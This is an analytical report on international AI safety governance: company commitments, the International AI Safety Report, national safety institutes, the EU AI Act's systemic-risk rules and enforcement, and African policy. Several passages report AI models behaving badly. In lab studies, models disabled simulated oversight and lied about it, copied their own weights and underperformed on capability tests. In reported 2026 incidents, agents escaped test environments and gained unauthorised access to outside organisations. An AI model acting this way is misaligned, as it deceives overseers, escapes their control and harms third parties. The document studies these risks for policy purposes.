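Companies, not governments, made the most demanding promise at any of the summits. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, a developer agrees to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without further safeguards
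3. explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds
4. not develop or release a model at all if it cannot do so
5. publish its safety framework in time for the Paris summit, and explain what part outsiders such as governments play in the process

Sixteen companies signed, nine of them American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China, joined later.

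The promise to stop development is serious, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. It faces no penalty under the commitments if it judges wrongly or changes a threshold. The ministers' separate plan to develop thresholds mattered because public thresholds would have given outsiders a common standard. Without them, a cautious company can set a strict limit while a competitor sets a loose one.

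The commitments did help establish the practice of publishing such frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, but publication isn't evidence that any company would actually stop a profitable model.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has stayed much closer to the original concern than the summits have, partly because of how it is written. Yoshua Bengio chairs an independent team of more than 30 writers. Outside specialists review the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior scientific advisers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it.

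Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line, but they can't remove a finding on loss of control from the International AI Safety Report. They can only argue against it. The tradeoff is that the findings don't bind governments, and the report makes no policy recommendations. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat, so the report also depends on continued support from a few places.

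The writers narrowed the 2026 edition to frontier risks partly because a new UN scientific panel would cover broader effects. The summits were moving the other way at the time. The edition's section on loss of control explains that a severe case would need three things together:

- The system has the abilities to undermine control, such as hiding what it does, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut it down.
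- It has a tendency to use them against people's wishes, because someone directed it to or because training gave it the wrong goals.
- People deploy it where it can do damage, for example with access to a power grid or permission to run code and make payments.

The evidence for the first two came mostly from laboratories. When researchers in one study told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. In at least one experiment, a model copied what it took to be its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another server. Other models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

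However, Bengio and colleagues found that agents still failed at long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing identity checks. They say the likelihood of the risk is uncertain and its severity potentially extreme, and note that experts disagree about both. Some of these reassuring findings are already out of date, since agents can now work alone for much longer and Kimi K3 has escaped a closed test environment.

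The United States backed the 2025 edition but not this one. Bengio said American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. China stayed involved and nominated a panel member. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang served as senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was again one of the writers.

Readers who don't know English have had less information available to them. The British government issued executive summaries in Arabic and Chinese for both the 2024 interim edition, the *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (UK government), and the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (UK government, 2025). A summary gives the main findings, but an official designing a test needs the detail in the full report.

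The 2026 edition reached other readers through the press and universities. The German technology site heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that existing safety measures were inadequate. China Daily covered the report in English and drew attention to China's own safety framework. Liu and Yuan (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, announced in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* that they had published a Chinese-language article on WeChat about whether the world had become safer since the first edition.

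Coverage of this kind is easier to find than signs that governments used the report. In a foreword, for example, India's technology minister highlighted tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which developers add safeguards once a model reaches a threshold. The British government expected the report to be showcased at the New Delhi summit, but the declaration that India produced that month included neither measure.

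### Four institutes compared

Other governments adapted the British and American model to bodies they already had.

| Country | Home and starting date | Mandate | Powers | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Science ministry, November 2023 | Serious risks to security, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | No power to demand access; developers cooperate voluntarily | About 200 staff; began with £50 million a year |
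| United States | National standards agency, announced November 2023 | Standards, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Began with about $10 million; far fewer staff than Britain |
| Singapore | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University, May 2024 | Testing methods, safer model design and checks on AI-made content | None over developers | Host centre began in 2022 with S$50 million |
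| South Korea | A state electronics research institute, November 2024 | Technical faults, misuse and loss of control | None of its own; a ministry enforces the country's AI law | Planned for about 30 staff |

Britain's institute grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI that recruited researchers from leading laboratories and universities. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the government changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A Chinese translator could use *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", in both names.

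The change narrowed the institute's work but kept loss of control within it. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results that the institute published in 2025 on the steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet. Two models from Anthropic and OpenAI did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other steps were less even. This institute's use of "security" was closer to the founding network's concern than a broad definition of safety would have been.

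The American institute began with a similar purpose. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023) reported that the institute would evaluate the most advanced models. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

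The new mandate kept tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and added assessments of foreign systems. The centre published a critical evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek that September. The department did not list loss of control among the main dangers. The omission was a setback for the original agenda, but wider membership did not cause it, since the American government made the change alone.

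Singapore gave the role of safety institute to an existing university centre for research on digital trust. The centre's work on model testing and safer design could apply to catastrophic risks as well as ordinary faults. It suits a country that builds few frontier models but wants businesses everywhere to trust its checks.

The Seoul summit had a direct effect in South Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported that President Yoon Suk-yeol, while chairing the summit, promised a Korean safety institute and support for an international network. The institute opened six months later. Its founding mandate includes possible loss of control over AI, and a national AI law that took effect in January 2026 gives it a legal basis. The law also requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce risks, so South Korea has moved further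 than Britain towards binding requirements.

### The network and its joint tests

In Seoul, leaders of the ten countries and the EU declared an ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported this as an agreement to launch one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 another title lost the word "safety" when the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

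China has never been a member of the network. The China AI Safety and Development Association gave foreigners a body to approach, but it appeared only after the network had formed. Sharing test methods is also difficult in practice, because an attacker could use methods for getting a model to help with weapons, and governments that distrust each other have good reason to withhold them. Chinese testers therefore have no regular part in comparing methods, although Chinese models are close to the frontier.

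The network's first three joint tests were mainly attempts to agree on how to test:

1. In late 2024 the British, American and Singaporean institutes led a trial on a Meta model. It covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages.
2. Singapore then led a larger test of safeguards in ten languages.
3. In 2025 members tested AI agents. One part examined fraud and leaks of private data, and the other examined skills useful in cyberattacks.

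In the second test, participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages that included Mandarin, Malay, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, and gave them to two freely available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third AI model and human speakers of each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the model's judgements differed materially from the human ones in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. If they had agreed, institutes could have safely automated much of this work.

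The forum's account of that test includes all ten founding members except the United States, so some joint work had gone ahead without the US even before the renaming.

The wider membership's request to test more languages improved work on catastrophic risk. Safety training often works less well outside English, and someone who wants help with a pathogen can exploit this by asking in a language that the developer hardly tested, or by mixing several languages in one prompt. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, uses the Singapore results in guidance on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. A critic could still call the testing a dilution of the original purpose, since the prompts mostly concerned everyday harms such as crime and breaches of privacy, and neither model was at the frontier.

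### Did wider membership cause the change?

The declarations only partly support the dilution argument. The two with the most signatories contain nothing on catastrophic harm. But the ministers' statement at Seoul, which has the clearest language on loss of control of any summit, had almost as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration. Its signatories included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The statement also has long passages on inclusion and development. Poorer countries were evidently willing to sign a warning about frontier AI if the text also covered their own priorities.

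The hosts' priorities probably mattered more than the number of countries taking part. France wanted investment and open models, and India wanted access to computing power and skills. The American government that took office in January 2025 stopped supporting the agenda its predecessor had helped create. Without negotiating drafts to show who removed which passages, the best evidence is the public objections, and the strongest came from the American government rather than from a newcomer.

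The signatures give some support to the case for broader agendas. China signed at Bletchley, didn't sign in Seoul and signed again in Paris, and the United States and Britain signed again in New Delhi. Apart from any declaration, regular meetings also help officials learn whom to call if a dangerous model appears. But broad attendance helps reduce catastrophic risk only if someone there raises the subject. The last two declarations contain no commitment that would reduce that risk, and the ministers' plan for thresholds, the best chance of one, lapsed between Seoul and Paris.

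The scientific report is a better model for keeping participation broad and the subject focused. More than 30 governments and organisations take part, yet its subject narrowed in 2026 because its writers control the text and another panel covers the other topics.

### Who still tests for catastrophe

Counting the organisations that test frontier models for catastrophic dangers is a fairer measure than counting words in declarations. Two of the network's ten founding members clearly do this testing in published work. Britain's institute tests whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, and whether they have abilities that could lead to loss of control. The American centre covers weapons and cyberattacks.

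Others come close. South Korea's institute has the mandate and regularly tests models in a national competition, and the EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers than any institute. Singapore has focused on safeguards and agents. Japan's institute described its methods and guides in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), but had published no tests of frontier models by August 2026. Canada's institute mainly supports research, Australia's is very new, France's was not set up to address loss of control, and Kenya has no comparable testing body.

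The count may be too low, because institutes have good reason to keep some results secret. Publishing exactly how a model helped with a pathogen, for example, would itself be dangerous. Still, the network has ten members, and only the two institutes that started this work in 2023 clearly do it. The network's growth has not stopped the testing, but it has added little to it so far. Both institutes also depend on developers for access, and one belongs to a government that has dropped loss of control from its list of main dangers.

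## Did continental Europe turn catastrophic risk into binding law?

The European Union's AI Office can order a developer to hand over information, give testers access to a model or take it off the market. The British and American institutes have no such powers. The office's authority comes from the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that governments elsewhere mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules. But most of the Act deals with dangers other than catastrophic risk, and its rules on the most capable models were added late in the drafting.

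### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product safety law, in which a company's duties depended on the intended use of its AI system. For example, a program that ranked job applicants was high-risk, but a spam filter was not. A large language model has no single intended use, so the draft barely covered models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released a year earlier.

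The Future of Life Institute criticised this gap in 2021. It wanted the developers of general-purpose systems to have duties of their own, since a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model can't retrain it or find out how it works. The Future Society, a non-profit founded at Harvard with staff in Brussels, argued along similar lines and later published a plan for duties that would increase with a model's capability. Large American technology companies lobbied for most of the responsibility to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use.

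In May 2022, before ChatGPT existed, France proposed duties for general-purpose systems while chairing the Council, where member states negotiate. The member states agreed on a version that December, six days after ChatGPT's release and too soon for it to have influenced the text. The advocates can therefore claim some credit for putting the subject on the agenda, though academics and consumer groups had argued for it too. ChatGPT then made the subject urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build. Its text was mainly about health, fundamental rights, democracy, the environment and copyright.

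In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly removed these duties. They argued in a joint paper that the EU should regulate uses of AI and leave model developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France had a start-up to protect in Mistral AI, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Mistral did not yet exist when France proposed the duties in 2022, which suggests that industrial interests explain much of the reversal.

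The negotiators reached a compromise that December. All developers of general-purpose models would have fairly light documentation and copyright duties, and only developers of the most capable models would have to address large-scale risks. The three governments got a code of practice as the main way to comply. They could also accept the threshold for the heavier duties, because no model Mistral had released came near it.

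### How the law picks out dangerous models

The Act calls these large-scale dangers systemic risks. A systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because many people use the model or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale.

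Nobody can measure all of that before a model is finished, so the law starts with a rough substitute. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic sums that a computer performs. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts. A common formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

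Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version comes to about 6.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

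A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, and can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisers. It needs this power because better methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing. A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. Under a recital (an explanatory passage in the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the threshold should therefore be adjusted over time. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

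### What developers must do

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a page from its online edition of the Act, sets out four duties for developers of models with systemic risk:

- test the model by recognised methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
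- protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and attack

These duties are short and general, so most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice of July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting nearly a thousand participants, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against risk. The code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources of loss of control.

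A signatory to the Code then follows much the same steps that companies promised in Seoul in 2024, from setting its own risk limits to withholding a model it can't make safe enough. The Code usually also requires outside evaluators and a report to the AI Office justifying the decision to release. The office can challenge a company's limits, which nobody had the power to do under the Seoul commitments.

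Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and criticised other parts of the Code as harmful to innovation, so it found the rules on catastrophe easier to accept than those on copyright. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

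A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by the duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### From extinction to systemic risk

In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction to the European Parliament in her annual State of the Union speech. The law that negotiators agreed three months later uses the term "systemic risk" and doesn't mention extinction. "Systemic risk" is financial regulators' term for failures that spread from bank to bank. EU lawyers had already used it in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires the largest online platforms to assess the harm they may do to society.

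The Act's recitals still show the imported concern. Recital 110 attributes several of its examples to "international approaches". One example, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", repeats the Bletchley Declaration of a month earlier word for word. Another, models that copy themselves or train other models, comes from the G7's Hiroshima code. These phrases are distinctive enough to show where the drafters found them, while the resemblances linking Chinese scientists to Chinese policy are much vaguer.

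The new vocabulary made agreement easier because a member of parliament who cared about discrimination and one who feared runaway AI could vote for the same clause without having to estimate the chance of human extinction. Officials could also use a familiar procedure, in which a company identifies risks, reduces them and keeps records that a regulator can inspect.

The change also hid how large the danger might be. The recital's worst case is a chain reaction that affects "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community, which is far less than the founding network feared. The legal definition doesn't distinguish permanent harm from harm a society can repair. One company could work mainly on disinformation and another on models that resist shutdown, and both could report that they had dealt with systemic risk. The Code reduces this problem by requiring companies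 to address loss of control, but only if they sign it.

### The European organisations behind the rules

The founding network's influence is clearest in the Act's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, it has 60 members, no more than three from any one country. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who for years ran the Cambridge centre that Jaan Tallinn helped start. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, led The Future Society's work on the Act. Bengio and FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave are also members. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself.

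This is close to what Haas would expect of an expert network. But its members only advise, and many of their colleagues on the panel specialize in law, ethics, robotics or conventional computer security.

Several smaller organisations on the continent took part as well:

- France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, dates from early 2025. It coordinates existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, and has no regulatory powers of its own. Its title includes the word *sécurité*, which can mean safety or security, as *anquan* can.
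- The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, trains researchers and campaigns for international limits on AI.
- The KIRA Center is a small think tank in Berlin. Its founder, Daniel Privitera, was a vice-chair of Bengio's group on the Code and a lead writer of the first *International AI Safety Report*.
- Alignment of Complex Systems, in Prague, is led by Jan Kulveit, who previously worked at Bostrom's Oxford institute. Kulveit and colleagues have argued that people could lose control gradually, as companies and governments come to need them less.
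- At ETH Zurich, Florian Tramèr's group studies how attackers get around the safeguards of AI models. Daniel Paleka, who has worked in the group, is on the scientific panel.

The Prague group's argument also points to a weakness in the law. The Act defines danger by the capabilities of individual models, but people might gradually lose influence to thousands of ordinary systems, none of which crosses a threshold.

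The campaigners now spend much of their effort on enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports on an open letter to EU leaders from CeSIA, The Future Society and the Swiss think tank Pour Demain. The signatories object that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

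### Enforcement so far

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also require safeguards or a recall. On 10 August 2026, detailed rules took effect on how its evaluators get access to a model and on proceedings that may lead to a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

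The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The office asked how companies keep people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how developers monitor a model after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices") reports that the office also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

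By then two incidents had given the rules a difficult first case. That summer an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall"; Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who in September told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), relying on a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. By late November,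 the only enforcement steps made public were requests for information.

The AI Act may not cover the lab incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press think this exclusion applies to the tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the investigation a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

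The Commission could counter that Article 55 requires developers to address risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. If a company later sells the model, the Commission could treat unsafe testing as a breach of that duty. The exemption would also be hard to claim for a model already on sale. The Act's research exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions either, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system's intended use, a definition that fits an escape poorly. A company that builds a very capable model and uses it only in its own laboratory has the strongest claim to be exempt, although the model could still escape.

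Staffing also limits enforcement. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counts 40 people working on AI safety, a fifth of the number at Britain's institute, which has no law to enforce. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Axel Voss, a German member of parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, found enforcement "not on the level" he wanted. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) ("EU AI regulation enters the stage of 'substantive enforcement'").

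### What the simplification law changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a simplification law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It explains that technical standards were late, many national authorities weren't ready, and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
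| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The law also gave the AI Office sole authority over most AI products made by the same corporate group that developed the underlying model. It called for more permanent technical staff at the office but left the funding to later budgets.

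The EU thus delayed its main protections against unfair hiring and credit decisions but kept the duties on catastrophic risk on schedule. The high-risk rules depend on unfinished standards and on authorities in 27 countries, whereas the duties on the largest models involve a few companies, one central office and a Code that already exists. Critics who think that attention to extreme risks displaces attention to present harms could cite the delay as an example, but the stated reasons for it don't support them.

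### Did other motives drive the law?

The opposing view is that the EU wanted a single market and protection for fundamental rights, and would have passed much the same law even if nobody had worried about extinction. In support of this view, the opening article of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) states that its purpose is to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI, with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission planned the Act before concern about catastrophic risk had much political support in Brussels, and the Parliament's 2023 text on foundation models was largely about rights. Officials still add threats to fundamental rights to the Code's four risks when they list the risks of the largest models, as in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*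 (2026).

Industrial policy explains many of the limits on the law, including the resistance of November 2023 and the reliance on a code of practice. In July 2025, after the Act had passed, Mistral and dozens of other European companies were still asking for a two-year pause on major parts of it. Within days, Mistral announced that it would sign the Code.

These motives explain the Act as a whole but not the details of its rules on the most capable models. A concern for rights would not by itself have produced a threshold based on training compute, or a requirement to test whether a model deceives people and resists shutdown. After ChatGPT, the EU would probably have put some duties on general-purpose models anyway, most likely on transparency, bias and copyright. The founding network and its European allies could supply much of the rest because a law with other purposes was already under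 negotiation. They also had to accept that it was basically a law about products on the market. If lawmakers had started from the fear of losing control, they would have had good reason to regulate models from the start of training, since a system can escape before anyone offers it for sale.

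## Did governments in the Global South adopt the concern?

The EU can make demands of frontier AI developers because those companies want to sell in its market. Few governments in Africa, Latin America or South Asia could threaten to ban a leading model and expect the developer to change it. The rest could still discuss catastrophic risk in their AI strategies, set up a body to study it, or press for international rules.

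### What African governments write about AI

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study from July 2026, examines 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten governments and the African Union (AU) from 2023 to 2026. It also examines the AI strategies and policy frameworks of 13 countries and the AU. The two researchers read every document in full and graded it by hand because they had too few texts for statistical methods.

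The paper graded each strategy on its tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety and practical detail. It then used the speeches to sort governments into champions of development, advocates of governance, and those that balanced the two.

Every strategy got the top grade for emphasis on development. Nigeria, for example, ties AI to its goal of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. The grades for safety varied.

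| Country | Attention to safety in its strategy | Attention to safety in its speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Ethiopia | Medium to high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium to high |
| Côte d'Ivoire and Zambia | Low | Low |

Morocco went further than any other country in stressing the risks of advanced AI. Nigeria's strategy includes a formal framework for assessing and classifying risks. Ethiopia's strategy scored fairly well, but its leaders rarely talked about safety in public. "Our slumber worries me more than AI", Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026.

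When governments did discuss safety, they nearly always meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or lost jobs, which the study calls "proximate" risks. They gave very little attention to what it calls "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the erosion of democratic oversight, and AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare.

One explanation is that immediate risks are easier to act on. They have identifiable victims, sometimes including the politicians themselves, and they fit existing laws on data and fraud. Poverty may be another reason, since a government short of hospitals may see AI safety as a luxury. The researchers think this is only part of the answer, because some of the harms have already arrived and technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

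### Concern in other words

The study could have missed some concern about catastrophe because it includes only speeches and statements that focus on AI. A minister who discussed autonomous weapons at a defence meeting, or engineered diseases at a health conference, would probably not appear. The African Union has raised the lack of rules on autonomous weapons and appointed experts to advise it on AI, peace and security. The researchers also left out some material because of language. This may matter because five of the six countries whose strategies got the lowest safety grade govern mainly in French or Arabic, although Morocco, which got a higher grade, does too.

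The study's categories are a bigger problem. It cites the warnings in Kenya's strategy about "data colonialism" and the power of online platforms as examples of attention to proximate risks. But these warnings are about dependence and concentrated power, which the study's own definition treats as structural. Kenya's government evidently does worry about losing control, though to foreign companies, and its worry resembles the Prague group's argument about a gradual loss of control.

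Reading such passages more generously would raise the grades for structural risk, but it probably wouldn't reveal much fear of AI escaping human control. The researchers knew the argument for that fear well and had discussed related ideas at an effective altruism conference in London, so they probably didn't overlook it. If anything, the safety grades overstate concern about catastrophe, because a government could earn a high grade with good provisions on privacy and ethics.

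### An African agenda with a wider meaning of safety

African researchers who work on AI safety also define it broadly. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a 2025 paper with 25 contributors, covers security, ethical, economic, environmental, technical and existential risks. One contributor, Cecil Abungu, has argued that poorer countries should fear highly capable AI.

One of its headings includes the words "loss of control", but the text below is about armed groups that might hijack military AI, private military companies that use AI without oversight, and drones that kill civilians. The danger is that the wrong people will take control of the machines. This is localisation as Acharya describes it, since a phrase from abroad has been applied to a fear that people in the Sahel already had.

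The paper proposes five steps:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, with priority for the people most vulnerable to harm.
2. Create an African AI Safety Institute.
3. Teach the public about AI and its risks.
4. Build early warning systems, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
5. Hold a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security.

The early warning systems would look for deepfakes and organised disinformation, whereas Chinese scientists used the same phrase for systems that detect models approaching dangerous thresholds. The proposed institute is closest to the founding network's agenda. It would test African models, study large-scale risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.

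When the paper appeared, no African country had a dedicated safety institute. An international index found activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed, and only Kenya combined government policy, government action and work by outside groups. The index's data stop in November 2023, so the situation has probably improved. In October 2026, for example, Eswatini launched an AI standards centre. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that the centre aims to protect consumers, help businesses adopt AI responsibly and reduce dependence on outside assessments. None of those aims is specific to catastrophic risk.

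### Kenya's seat in the network

Kenya is the only African member of the international network of safety institutes. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Philip Thigo, the president's envoy on technology, represented the country at the first meeting in San Francisco. Membership doesn't show how much influence Kenya has, so *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the network's three joint tests.

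In the second test, Kenyan staff judged models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, they designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the tests. Singapore and Britain led the third test, and Kenya's tasks went through their scoring system. Lack of money may not be the reason, because there is no record of Canada running a model either. The documents don't show whether either country wanted to run one.

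This division of labour caused a practical problem in the third test. Automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyans, who were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili, had little control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to models and lead at least one part of a test.

Kenya reportedly has an AI Safety Institute with a permanent evaluation team and a mandate of several years, though apparently no computers of its own. Few legal obligations support its work. International Science Council (2026) notes that the country had no dedicated AI law and relied on its Data Protection Act of 2019. Most money for AI research there came from foreign grants and multinational companies.

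Kenya's recent initiatives have moved towards other subjects. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that the government is working on a declaration on AI safety with countries including Australia and Britain, and that protecting children is a particular focus. Later in September 2026, Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research. Whitehead (2026) points out in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that the signing came days after the company named Kenya in a report on threats.

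Kenyan officials also have access to the original argument. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) describes a meeting at Daystar University where policymakers and academics heard the main findings of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

### Groups that carried the original concern

The ILINA Program in Kenya is the clearest example of an African organization that adopted the founding network's concern. Its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invited applicants to study how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risk, so ILINA probably didn't think those governments were already worried.

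The ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists more practical governance topics for the next round. They include advice for African policymakers, the influence of EU law, and tests of whether people can misuse AI for manipulation or for biological and chemical harm. Another topic is threat modelling, which means working out step by step how frontier AI could cause harm in poorer countries. The programme's purpose has changed less than its topics, and *Junior Research Fellowship*, a 2026 advertisement for the programme, still describes its subject as AI and global catastrophic risks.

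ILINA paid its fellows $3,500 each in 2024. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a request on the fundraising site Manifund, it asked for $12,000 per fellow to match similar fellowships elsewhere. It told donors that it had helped Africans join leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, but did not say how many.

Nigerian groups are trying to build a larger audience. One reported on Manifund that it had organised the country's first AI safety summit, with the head of the national information technology agency as keynote speaker. This suggests the group has access to a senior official, but it isn't evidence of what the official thinks about catastrophe. Another group, AI Safety Hub Nigeria, plans to open branches at four to six universities in its first year, according to *Young African researchers working on AI*.

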